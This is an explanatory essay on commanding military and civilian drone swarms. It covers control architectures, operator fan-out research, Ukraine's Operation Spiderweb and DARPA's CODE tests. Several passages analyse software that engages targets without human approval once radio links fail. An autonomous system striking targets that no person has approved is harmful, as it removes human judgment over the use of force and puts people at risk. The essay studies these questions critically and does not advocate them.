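# Drone swarms and the limits of controlling each drone individually

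## What is a drone swarm, and what does controlling one mean?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that coordinate to carry out a shared task. Armed forces hope to use swarms to search large areas, overwhelm air defences and shield ships or convoys, and civilian researchers are developing them for disaster relief. Part of the appeal is that one person would be in charge of many aircraft. By contrast, *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) cites an estimate that keeping one Predator, a large military drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people.

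That person cannot fly each aircraft by hand, so software has to make some of the choices a pilot would otherwise make. The swarm controller is the software that turns orders for the group into actions by each drone. It may run on one computer or across all the drones. The term never refers to the human commander. The main dispute about commanding swarms is how much the swarm controller should decide.

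### Which groups of drones count as swarms

Coordination is what makes a group of drones a swarm, according to both Kallenborn and a report by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN's disarmament research institute. Size is a poor test, since Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts accept a swarm of two robots while others set the minimum at 40. Distance is also a poor test, because Kallenborn counts drones as a single swarm if they pursue the same objective and automatically share information that affects their actions, even if they are miles apart.

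By that test, many well-known "swarms" are not swarms. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an outside computer commanded them all and the drones made no decisions. News reports also called a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy a swarm, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it involved several remotely controlled aircraft flown separately.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, is harder to classify. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, pilots flew the drones remotely, and if a link lagged or failed, onboard software trained on images of bombers took over and finished the attack. The article treats a swarm as more than a mass launch when its drones can identify targets and fly without continuous steering. But a drone can complete its own attack without coordinating with its neighbours,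 and the article mentions no sharing of information or division of targets in the strike, so by the coordination test it was a mass launch of partly autonomous drones.

Some writers use an even stricter definition. In *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, Bates and Quick (2025) say they have found no true swarm anywhere. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. One operator runs the Blue drones in scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones share a picture of the battle, assign one drone to each target and carry on when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Only Red meets their definition of a swarm. Bates heads a startup that licenses software for the Red approach, so she has a commercial interest in the strict definition, but the difference between the two forces is real.

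Distinctions based on how drones coordinate are of little use to people defending against them, who cannot see what produces the coordination. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Defining the Swarm* (2022), written when NATO had no agreed definition, therefore proposes to count as a swarm any formation of multiple entities that displays coordinated behaviour towards an objective. This definition suits defenders, but someone commanding a swarm also needs to know what is happening inside it.

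*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems partly by how people operate them. An operator steers the swarm, or subsets of it, collectively and does not control every unit separately. If that is part of the definition, then the claim that nobody can control a swarm drone by drone is true by definition, and it is not evidence about what a person could do with a hundred aircraft. If swarms are defined by coordination alone, the claim needs evidence.

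### Four ways to organise a swarm

The standard classification comes from Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) distinguishes four forms of control, from the most centralised to the least.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which gives each its task. Air traffic control works much the same way: aircraft coordinate through the tower and not with each other. Hierarchical control adds layers, as in an army, where a platoon commander instructs squad leaders, who instruct their soldiers. Under consensus coordination, the drones decide among themselves by voting or by auction. For instance, each drone might bid for a search area based on how close it is, and the nearest would take the job. In emergent coordination, there is no planner or vote. Each drone reacts to its neighbours, like a starling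 in a flock, and the group's movement results from thousands of small adjustments.

| Form | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Finds a good plan quickly, but is slow to send orders to a large group | High | Low: needs a lot of bandwidth, and everything depends on one planner |
| Hierarchical | Squads can react locally; orders take longer to pass down as the group grows | Fairly high | Moderate: no single link carries everything |
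| Consensus | Reacts locally, but may need several rounds to agree | Lower | Good: needs little bandwidth and has no single point of failure |
| Emergent | Reacts at once, but may be slow to reach the best solution | Lowest | Highest: drones that only watch each other send no signals to jam |

The speed column combines planning speed and reaction speed, which favor different kinds of control. A central planner has all the available information and can reach a decent plan quickly, while a drone that needs nobody's permission can respond sooner to whatever appears in front of it. Scharre illustrates the second advantage with the D-Day airdrop over Normandy. The drop scattered the paratroopers and wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, yet the small groups that resulted, acting on simple guidance, were nearly impossible for the Germans to counter. The disadvantage is that nobody, including the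 commander, can predict exactly what such groups will do.

These forms are less rigid than they look in the table. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a centrally controlled swarm that replaces a lost leader by a fixed rule, such as passing control to the drone with the lowest tail number. Scharre thought the best swarm would switch between forms, using bandwidth when it was available and otherwise falling back on decentralised decisions.

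How a swarm is organised does not determine how much freedom its human commander has given it. A commander could give a centrally organised swarm a very broad objective, or an emergent one an order as narrow as "spread out".

### What a person can order

People can give drones orders at four levels. At the lowest, a person steers the drone with a stick or a keyboard. At the next level, the person assigns one drone a task, such as filming a particular bridge, and the drone flies itself there. Both levels are individual control, because a person decides what each drone does.

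At the next two levels, the commander controls the drones as a group. The commander can order a tactic, a prepared group behaviour such as surveying a building, and leave the software to pick the drones and their routes. Or the commander can set a mission objective, such as finding the survivors in a flooded district, and leave the software to work out which tasks would achieve it. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), an interview recorded for the US Army, Scharre placed the main divide between the second level and the third. A person who sends vehicles off one at a time, and hears back from each, can handle only a single-digit number. For someone tasking the swarm as one unit, he said, size is "basically limitless", because the order is the same for 50 drones or 1,000. This is true of giving the order, but less obviously true of understanding what the 1,000 drones then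 do.

Verbruggen also describes less direct methods. An operator can change a setting such as the minimum distance between drones, steer one drone that the others respond to, or place virtual markers on a map that attract or repel the group. These methods all depend on how the drones react, so the results are harder to predict than those of a rehearsed tactic.

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it feasible to tell a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, provided that programmers had first defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". They thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out a broader objective like "take that hill". The Pentagon now wants something much closer to the second kind of order. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) helped to launch a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns a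 commander's intent into instructions for machines. A general quoted in the announcement (DIU, 2026) asked for plain-language orders stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a November statement that the programme had moved forward and that results would follow when the contest ends.

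A single mission can use several levels of control. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo flights in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly themselves without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and steers each by hand only in the final minutes, when it most needs a pilot. The staggered take-offs presumably help, since the drones need not all arrive at once. The ministry credits the method with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month.

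### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

Control depends on when the person makes decisions as well as on the level of their orders. Under an approval rule, the software proposes an action and waits for the person's decision. In CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for drones that work together under jamming, the vehicles presented recommendations and a supervisor accepted or rejected them. Scharre suggested having one person specialise in approving the use of force while others set goals and monitor the vehicles' health.

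Under a veto rule, the software goes ahead unless someone stops it. This takes less of the supervisor's time, but it works only if the supervisor is following events closely enough to object. Verbruggen notes that supervising automated systems causes boredom and lapses of attention, and that a person who suddenly has to step in needs time to understand what is going on.

The third method is to set limits before launch. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones worked out their paths in flight, so no such plans could exist. Instead, the planners had to supply a "box" of airspace within which the drones could fly any path. A mandate is an objective together with its limits on area, time, targets and force.

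If the human doesn't reply, drones under a veto rule go ahead with a proposed action, while drones under an approval rule don't. Limits set beforehand need no reply, so they are the only one of the three that works unchanged after the radio link is lost. Any of the three can accompany any level of order, so a commander might set a very broad objective and still insist on approving every strike.

### The argument for handing over goals

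Many writers hold that large swarms force people to give up detailed control. Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human attention is limited, so one person can steer or task only a few drones at a time.
2. Radio links fail, through jamming, terrain or distance.
3. Even with a working link, events may move faster than a person can reply.
4. So individual control fails for a large swarm.
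5. So people must command the group, and leave software to decide which drone does what.
6. So the software needs goal-level authority: permission to interpret an objective, and to choose and rank the tasks that serve it, without further human approval.

The first three steps are factual claims whose truth depends on the drones and the mission. For the first, researchers measure fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage with acceptable performance. Step 4 needs the words "by one person" because an organisation can always add operators. Scharre proposed splitting a swarm, or the work of running it, among several people when the load becomes too great for one. But adding an operator for every few drones would lose the saving in crew that made swarms attractive. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli go further, calling direct control of individual robots "both impossible and counterproductive" because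 swarms depend on algorithms for spacing, flight paths and the division of tasks.

Step 6 is a separate inference because it concerns who picks the tasks, whereas steps 1 to 5 concern who picks the drones. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to survey three buildings in a set order. The software chooses the aircraft, plots the routes and replaces any drone that crashes. Nobody is controlling drones individually, so the commander has accepted everything up to step 5, but the software hasn't decided which building matters or what the survey is for. If the commander instead orders the swarm to make the district safe for a convoy, the software has to decide what "safe" means and whether to check rooftops before roads.

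The argument gets from the first kind of order to the second only if we also assume that, for some missions, no list of prepared tactics will be good enough, whether a person chooses from it or a plan fixes the choice before launch. The best support for this assumption comes from Verbruggen, who warns that prepared tactics reflect their designers' intentions and leave operators little room to change course when the situation changes. A swarm that loses its link halfway through a mission could be stuck with the wrong tactic. We can't infer from the limits of human attention how often this would happen or how much freedom would fix the problem, because both depend on the particular mission.

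The early statements of the argument stop short of its last step. Scharre wrote in 2015 that as swarms grow, human control "must shift increasingly to the swarm as a whole", which is step 5. His examples of such control ranged from a detailed human plan, which the swarm adapts as conditions change, to a bare task like "find enemy targets". Verbruggen treated similar facts about attention, bandwidth and delay as a warning, and urged the EU to address human control in the swarm research it funds. She expected operators to rely mostly on playbooks of predefined tactics. A recent restatement, *GURU* (2026), says that direct control of each vehicle "does not scale" to large teams. Instead of piloting, the human sets mission intent and constraints, handles exceptions and gives authorisation. A person therefore keeps some of the approvals that step 6 would remove.

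## How many drones can one person direct individually?

The argument for handing goals to software starts from the claim that one person can steer or task only a few drones. The number depends on how long each drone can fly without help and how much of the operator's time it takes when it needs help. Researchers have combined these two times in a simple formula, and much of the later work explains why real operators manage fewer drones than it predicts.

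### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. A drone under individual control alternates between the two, so a full cycle lasts NT + IT seconds, and the drone occupies its operator for only IT of them. The operator can spend the rest of the cycle on other drones. Fan-out (FO), the largest number of drones that fits, is therefore

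FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the drone that the operator is dealing with at that moment.

Suppose a drone flies well for 300 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The formula gives 300/15 + 1 = 21 drones. While one drone flies unattended, the operator deals with the other 20 and returns to it just as it needs help again.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested an early version of the formula on simulated search robots and illustrated it with two extreme cases. A car needs steering almost all the time it is moving, so one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may run for months after a day of set-up, so one person can look after a great many.

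The formula can also be used to find how long each drone must manage alone for one person to direct a given number. If one person directs 100 drones and each needs 10 seconds of attention, attending to the other 99 takes 990 seconds, so every drone must manage alone for 16.5 minutes. The formula puts no limit on this time. A cargo drone crossing open country might well manage that long, while a drone searching a building would probably need help much sooner. Olsen and Wood point out that neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, because the more obstacles a robot meets that it cannot handle, the sooner someone has to step in.

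Interaction time is hard to shorten. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, deciding what it should do next, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part, so better joysticks and menus can save only a little time. They also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more of them to check. If checking added a tenth of a second per drone, each interaction would take 10 seconds longer with a fleet of 100, and the neglect time needed in the example above would double to 1,980 seconds.

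### Why operators fall short of the formula

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption and counted the time drones spend waiting. They describe three kinds of waiting. In interaction waiting, the operator is attending to the drone but still working out what to do. In queue waiting, the operator is busy with another drone. In waiting caused by a loss of situation awareness, the operator has not noticed that the drone needs help.

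Cummings and Mitchell treat interaction waiting as part of IT. They add up the queues and the unnoticed problems as waiting time (WT) and put the total in the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, 15 seconds of waiting cuts fan-out from 21 drones to 300/30 + 1 = 11.

This is a strict way to count queues. While one drone waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as the other drone's interaction time. A commander who doesn't mind a few drones circling idly could run more than 11. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an accurate prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

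To measure the waiting, they asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. The drones started with assigned routes and targets. The operators watched the drones' progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the experiment, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person used one of four planning displays, ranging from a plain table to software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Each person did one session with seven changes of plan and another with 13.

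Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. People forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. Including the waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% fall came with the display that fired unless someone objected, which is called management by exception and is an example of the veto rule described earlier. Software had taken over the routine actions, but people still failed to notice when the plan needed changing.

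One of the displays highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to reschedule them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell judged that, in the harder session, these users were overloaded and couldn't control even four drones effectively. The study was small, with three people per display. Everyone supervised four drones, so the predicted capacities come from putting the measured times into the formula, not from testing fleets of different sizes.

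How busy an operator can be also limits the number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator running 21 drones in the first example would be busy all the time. Keeping to 70% reduces the number to 14, even with no waiting. For 100 drones at 10 seconds each, the same limit raises the necessary neglect time from 16.5 minutes to nearly 24.

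If the main problem is that people fail to notice trouble, one remedy is for robots to report it. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis describe experiments with simulated rescue robots that signalled when they were stuck. The signals improved performance, but operators did worse when the screen showed one request at a time, oldest first, than when it showed the whole list. In a second experiment, where faults took different times to fix, showing the quickest repair first also led to better results on several measures than showing the oldest request first. This remedy works only for faults that a robot can detect, so it would not help with a drone that films the wrong bridge without detecting the error.

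Sycara and Lewis also question whether fan-out is a hard limit. They cite experiments in which performance per robot declined smoothly as the team grew, with no sudden drop at the predicted limit. Operators can give each robot a little less attention when they are busy and catch up when things are quiet. A fan-out of 11 is therefore better read as the team size at which performance starts to fall below an agreed standard.

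### What the operator believes about the drone

Neglect time depends partly on the person, not just the machine. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by placing simulated robots at random, giving them random goals and timing how long they ran before they arrived or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone, because users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. Users also gave the robots short journeys because they didn't trust them to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another.

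Two decades later, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can actually work by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The actual time sets the upper limit on fan-out. The less accurate the operator's estimate, the further fan-out falls below that limit.

Making drones more capable raises the number an operator can direct only if the operator learns how far to trust them. In the 21-drone example, each drone can work alone for 300 seconds. An operator who trusts a drone for only 120 seconds will keep returning early and, by the simple formula, can handle only 120/15 + 1 = 9 drones. An operator who trusts it for 600 seconds will return too late, and the drone will spend half its time alone stuck or idle.

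In the experiment by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one came closer. A second study in a different simulation, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), also found the new model more accurate. These simulations are simpler than any battlefield. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two versions of an escape-room game in which a player sends robots to fetch keys that open locks. In the simpler version, players estimate how long each robot will be busy, which can be calculated from its distance and speed. Estimating how long a drone will last in bad weather or under fire is much harder.

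Measured fan-outs are far below 100. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reviews earlier work in which the ratio ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12–16 robots. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson say that normal practice is still at most one robot per person, but their source dates from 2005. The Ukrainian cargo flights described earlier already exceed that ratio, with one operator switching between several drones.

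### When the drones depend on one another

The fan-out formula applies to robots that work independently, but drones in a swarm coordinate. If the operator has to do the coordinating, the operator's workload can grow much faster than the number of drones. Sycara and Lewis sort commands by how fast the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, borrowing the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms.

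| Operator's effort | Notation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, whatever the number of robots | O(1) | Drawing one search area on a map for the whole group |
| Proportional to the number of robots | O(n) | Setting each drone's route; identifying victims; approving targets |
| Faster than proportional | O(>n) | Timing several drones' routes so that they attack together; pushing a box with two robots |

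An operator's work multiplies when robots affect each other, as when two of them push a box. When one robot pushes a corner, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other robot push the opposite corner, and then the first robot needs attention again. Any two drones might get in each other's way, and there are 45 such pairs among ten drones and 4,950 among 100. Most of those pairs will never meet, but a person who had to keep them all apart would run out of time with far fewer drones than the simple formula predicts.

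Software can handle this coordination by keeping the drones apart and adjusting their timing, while a person still assigns each drone its task. The person's effort is then again roughly proportional to the number of drones. The difficulty of coordinating a swarm by hand is therefore a good reason to automate spacing and timing, but not a reason to let software choose the tasks.

Constant-effort commands let one person direct more drones, but with less influence over what happens inside the search area. Sycara and Lewis note that a swarm's designers largely fix its goals and behaviour in advance, leaving the operator mostly simple orders such as moving the whole swarm somewhere else. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found the same trade-off in experiments, where commanding robots in groups allowed larger teams but made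 it harder for the operator to observe and direct each one.

A group order may also create tasks that a person must handle one at a time. One command can send 100 drones to look for flood survivors, but if a person must check every possible sighting, the work grows with the number of sightings. Similarly, if a person must approve each strike, the work grows with the number of strikes.

### Keeping track of a changing swarm

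Fan-out calculations usually assume a fixed number of drones, but a real swarm loses some and gains others. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied these changes with 34 participants recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from one to seven.

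The effort people reported depended partly on what they had just seen. After the swarm shrank by two drones, they tended to find the new clip as hard as, or harder than, one with the same number of drones that followed no change. After it grew by two, they tended to find the new clip as easy or easier. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones between clips and improved when it shrank by eight, but the previous clip no longer affected reported effort. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh.

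This matters for any plan to share a swarm among several people, because an operator who suddenly takes over eight of a colleague's drones may lose track of some. But participants in the experiment only monitored drones and gave no orders, so the results cannot show how many drones a person can command. Hunt and colleagues say that software could do most of this monitoring, so operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Evidence on the workload of giving orders comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme in which one person commanded more than 100 robots.

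### Adding pilots

Fan-out is a limit per operator, so enough operators may still be able to control each drone in a large group individually. Directing 100 drones would take ten operators at a fan-out of 11, or 25 at a fan-out of four. This arithmetic works if the drones' tasks are independent. Sycara and Lewis say that, under the same condition, adding operators raises the number of robots a team can control.

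Extra operators don't always produce proportionally better results. Whetten and colleagues had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs, using simulated robots to search for explosives. In one version, pairs found about seven bombs on average and single operators found five. In another, pairs found about 30 mines and single operators found 28. This was partly because the exercise had only six bomb-hunting robots and five buildings, and because the mines became harder to find as the easy ones ran out. A second person did make the job easier. In the version with mines, people in pairs each answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and they reported less mental effort and time pressure.

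Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, is the clearest example of individual control on a large scale. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that evening that 117 drones had taken part "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved" (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). That phrase is the main evidence for one pilot per drone. Vasyl Malyuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), gave a compatible account but no number of operators. He said he had gathered the best drone operators from the service's special operations unit at a control point, and that each received a particular aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'*, 2025). Fewer pilots would have been enough if the drones had flown in waves, but according to the SBU's *June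 1, 2025*, all 117 attacked simultaneously, at four airfields.

Taken literally, the president's phrase means that the operation needed well over 100 skilled pilots at once. Forces News, relaying an investigation by the Wall Street Journal, reports that the pilots were among Ukraine's best and had trained for months, flying all day to build up endurance. Preparation for the whole operation took a year and a half, but much of that work went into smuggling the drones into Russia, which a swarm with one commander would also have required.

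Every drone also needed its own connection to its pilot. According to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, each drone carried a small computer, a webcam and a mobile modem, and sent live video to its pilot over Russia's phone networks. Autopilot software kept the drones stable when commands were delayed. The attack depended on more than 100 video connections over networks that Russia controlled, and CSIS advises defenders to keep attackers from using mobile networks.

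The mission suited this method unusually well. The bombers were parked and planners could choose the targets beforehand, so the pilots had little need to coordinate with one another. A hundred pilots chasing moving vehicles and reassigning targets whenever a drone was shot down would have needed to coordinate much more.

Even with so many pilots, some drones may have finished their flights without a pilot's control. Janes, a defence publisher, quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and continued along a preplanned route using artificial intelligence, but Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, says the operation involved no autonomous flight control. The SBU is in a better position to know, although it has an interest in making its drones sound advanced.

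## What happens to control when the radio link is lost?

Extra pilots help only while their commands reach the drones. If the radio link fails, even a pilot with only one drone can neither receive its sensor data nor send it commands. The drone's neglect time in the fan-out formula must then be at least as long as the outage, however quick the operator is.

When the radio link is lost, a commander can't send a new objective to the whole swarm, just as they can't send a new route to a single drone. Until the link returns, people control the swarm only through decisions they made before the outage.

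### Which links fail, and how badly

A swarm depends on radio links to its operator, often over a long distance, and on links between the drones. For *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre asked Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, about jamming. Tousley expected jamming, but not everywhere all the time. He contrasted jamming a 1,000-mile link with jamming communication between two missiles 300 metres apart.

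If only the operator's link fails, the drones can still share what they find, divide the work and cover for lost drones. If only the links between drones fail, the operator may still be able to reach each drone but must coordinate them. If both fail, each drone has only its last instructions to follow.

Distance, reflections at low altitude, interference and antennas that swing out of line in fast turns can interrupt short radio links too, according to *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026). Drones searching a large area have to spread out, which weakens their links.

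When a drone goes silent, the others can't easily tell whether it has crashed or only lost its radio. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a design in which the drones exchange regular "heartbeat" signals. If a drone's heartbeat stops for long enough, the software drops it from the roster and divides its search area among the others. If the silent drone is still flying, two drones may search the same ground. That wastes battery on a rescue mission, but on a strike mission two drones might attack the same target.

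A poor link still allows some kinds of control. DARPA told CODE's developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre calculates that a picture clear enough to show a military vehicle takes up 10 to 20 kilobytes, so the link could carry one every two or three seconds. A person could approve targets from such pictures but couldn't steer a drone by them. The aircraft would have to share the link, so if 30 of them each found a target at the same moment, sending all the pictures would take between 48 and 96 seconds. That delay would matter little for a fixed target such as a bridge, but a truck moving at 15 metres per second could travel more than a kilometre in that time.

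A link can also fail in only one direction. The commander may be able to order a recall but receive no reports showing whether the swarm has obeyed, or may see a mistake in the reports but be unable to send an order to stop it. *A Communication-Efficient Digital Twin Framework for PSO-Based Swarm Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) covers both cases for drones that search for a leak with help from a central server. In each case, the drone keeps searching with the last information it received. It also moves randomly within safe limits, which improves its chance of reconnecting.

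### CODE's design

DARPA created the Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program for missions with poor radio links. The agency launched it in 2014 with three planned phases and $54.3 million for contractors, according to *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). Existing missiles could not adapt to a changing situation, and existing drones were "tightly tied to human operators", according to DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015).

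The original design required a supervisor to approve the drones' recommendations, so it depended on a working link. Under the plan in DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), the supervisor could also respond to a recommendation by telling the drones to collect more data. One person would command six or more aircraft, whereas each existing drone needed several people.

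DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) describes software that could carry out a new plan without waiting for approval if rules that people had set before the mission allowed it. A commander could circle some aircraft on a screen, name them Group 1, circle part of the map and tell Group 1 to search it. The software then divided the search among those aircraft and gave their previous tasks to the rest of the team.

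Scharre describes two CODE videos that illustrate the difference. In one, an operator sends a group of aircraft to find and destroy anti-aircraft guns inside a box on the map. The aircraft identify a missile system with 90% confidence, present a strike plan with a photo and an estimate of the damage nearby, and wait for the operator to click "Yes". In the other, two teams are heading to a target that a person has chosen when a more urgent one appears. One team diverts to attack it without asking permission, although a supervisor is watching and could intervene. If the link failed, the aircraft in the first video would have to hold their fire, while those in the second could attack.

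DARPA's instructions to developers left both options open. Developers had to give the commander enough information to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase comes from the US policy on autonomous weapons, which does not ban such weapons.

### The Yuma tests

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each led a team that flew early versions of CODE at China Lake in California. These flights mostly tested the software framework and the test equipment, and DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). The more demanding tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

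The first test series at Yuma lasted three weeks and combined up to six live aircraft with 24 simulated ones. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander gave the aircraft their mission objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off communications and GPS for extended periods, and the aircraft worked together to navigate, search, and locate and engage targets. Planners had chosen some targets in advance, while others appeared during the mission. The air defences protecting the targets were simulated, and the live aircraft were stand-ins for strike aircraft.

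CODE's final demonstration, in February 2019, used six live Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, the team used virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to disrupt the mission. According to DARPA (2019), the swarm met its objectives even with communications down and GPS unavailable. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. CODE let the aircraft share information and change their plans when something new appeared.

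People therefore specified the mission's purpose, the software's tactics, the rules that applied and the locations of some targets. After the link failed, the aircraft divided up the tasks and decided where to fly and how to respond to new threats. They also engaged targets that nobody had picked out beforehand. DARPA does not report what rules governed those engagements, or whether a person approved any of them during moments of radio contact.

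The tests are good evidence that a small team can keep working together after losing contact with its commander, but weaker evidence about large swarms, because no more than six real aircraft with real radios were ever in the air at once. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, and the testers scaled the threats down to match. Neither announcement gives a success rate, a count of mistaken engagements or a comparison with drones that kept to their old plan.

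The US Navy took over the software in 2019, and later flights stayed small. In October 2020, General Atomics flew one real Avenger, a large jet-powered drone, with five virtual wingmen, according to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission*. Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2024), describes a US Army exercise in which three drones searched for threats. The team switched off the command link from the ground, and the drones finished their mission without it. The strike at the end of the exercise was simulated. RTX sells the software, and switching off one link is an easier test than jamming, which can make several links come and go unpredictably.

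OFFSET put more than 100 robots under one commander, but it relied on working links. DARPA therefore tested large numbers and lost links separately.

### What it means to retain "mission plan intent"

DARPA said of the 2018 result that when communications failed, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent". On a modest reading, they kept the plan's objectives in memory and found new ways to meet them when the original routes and assignments no longer worked. The tests support that reading, and this ability is a real advance over a drone that can only repeat its last programmed mission.

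Soldiers use "intent" in a stronger sense, to mean the purpose behind an order. A subordinate who knows the purpose can depart from the order when following it would no longer serve that purpose. Suppose a commander orders the destruction of a missile battery so that helicopters can fly safely through a valley. The link fails and the battery moves 80 kilometres away. A lieutenant who understood the purpose would probably let it go. Aircraft that had stored only the objective "destroy the battery" might chase it. DARPA describes no test in which following the stated objective would have defeated its purpose.

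The commander could handle this case without letting the software interpret the order, by adding a condition before launch such as "attack the battery only if it is within 30 kilometres of the valley". That works for changes that planners foresee and the drones can detect. For changes that nobody foresaw, the software would have to reason about the purpose of the order.

Suppose the battery stays put but headquarters cancels the helicopter flight. The attack no longer has a purpose, but nothing in the valley looks different. Even drones with complete freedom to interpret their orders would still attack, because the news hasn't reached them. Wider authority lets a swarm use the information it has better, but it can't supply information that only the commander has.

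If planners decide before launch that radars matter more than supply trucks, a drone that diverts to a pop-up radar is applying a human ranking. If the software works out that ranking itself, it is using goal-level authority. DARPA's CODE programme seems closer to the first case. Its developers selected about 20 autonomous behaviours, and Jean-Charles Ledé, who had managed the programme, described the concept as "play-based tactics". That suggests the aircraft mostly chose among prepared moves, but it isn't clear from DARPA's accounts how they ranked pop-up targets.

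### Keeping the link with cables and relays

An alternative to giving drones more authority is to make the link harder to break. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, and radio jamming does not affect the signal inside. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Pilots therefore still control the drones in many attacks near the front, despite jamming.

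A fibre-optic drone has to carry its cable on a spool, which limits its range and payload (dekoder, *Glasfaser-Drohne*, 2026). Longer spools are coming onto the market, including reels of up to 100 kilometres that a Chinese company sells in Russia (Safronov, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026). However, a reel that long leaves less capacity for anything else. Supply can also be a problem. A Ukrainian defence firm reported a tenfold rise in fibre prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*.

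Controlling drones by cable removes the need for a radio link, but with one pilot per cable, 100 drones still need 100 pilots. The cables could in principle run to a swarm controller on the ground, which would steer all the drones according to one commander's orders for the group. But the drones would have to avoid tangling their cables, which would restrict how they move around one another.

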